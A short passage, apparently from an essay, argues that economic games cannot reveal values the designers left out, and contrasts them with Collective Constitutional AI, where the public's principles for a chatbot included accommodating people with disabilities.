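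Researchers can't learn from the game about anything they left out of it. Players can choose between two ways to divide a fund, but they can't say that rich players should start with less, or that someone who is ill should not have to contribute. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's list of principles for a chatbot included adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list did not specifically mention.
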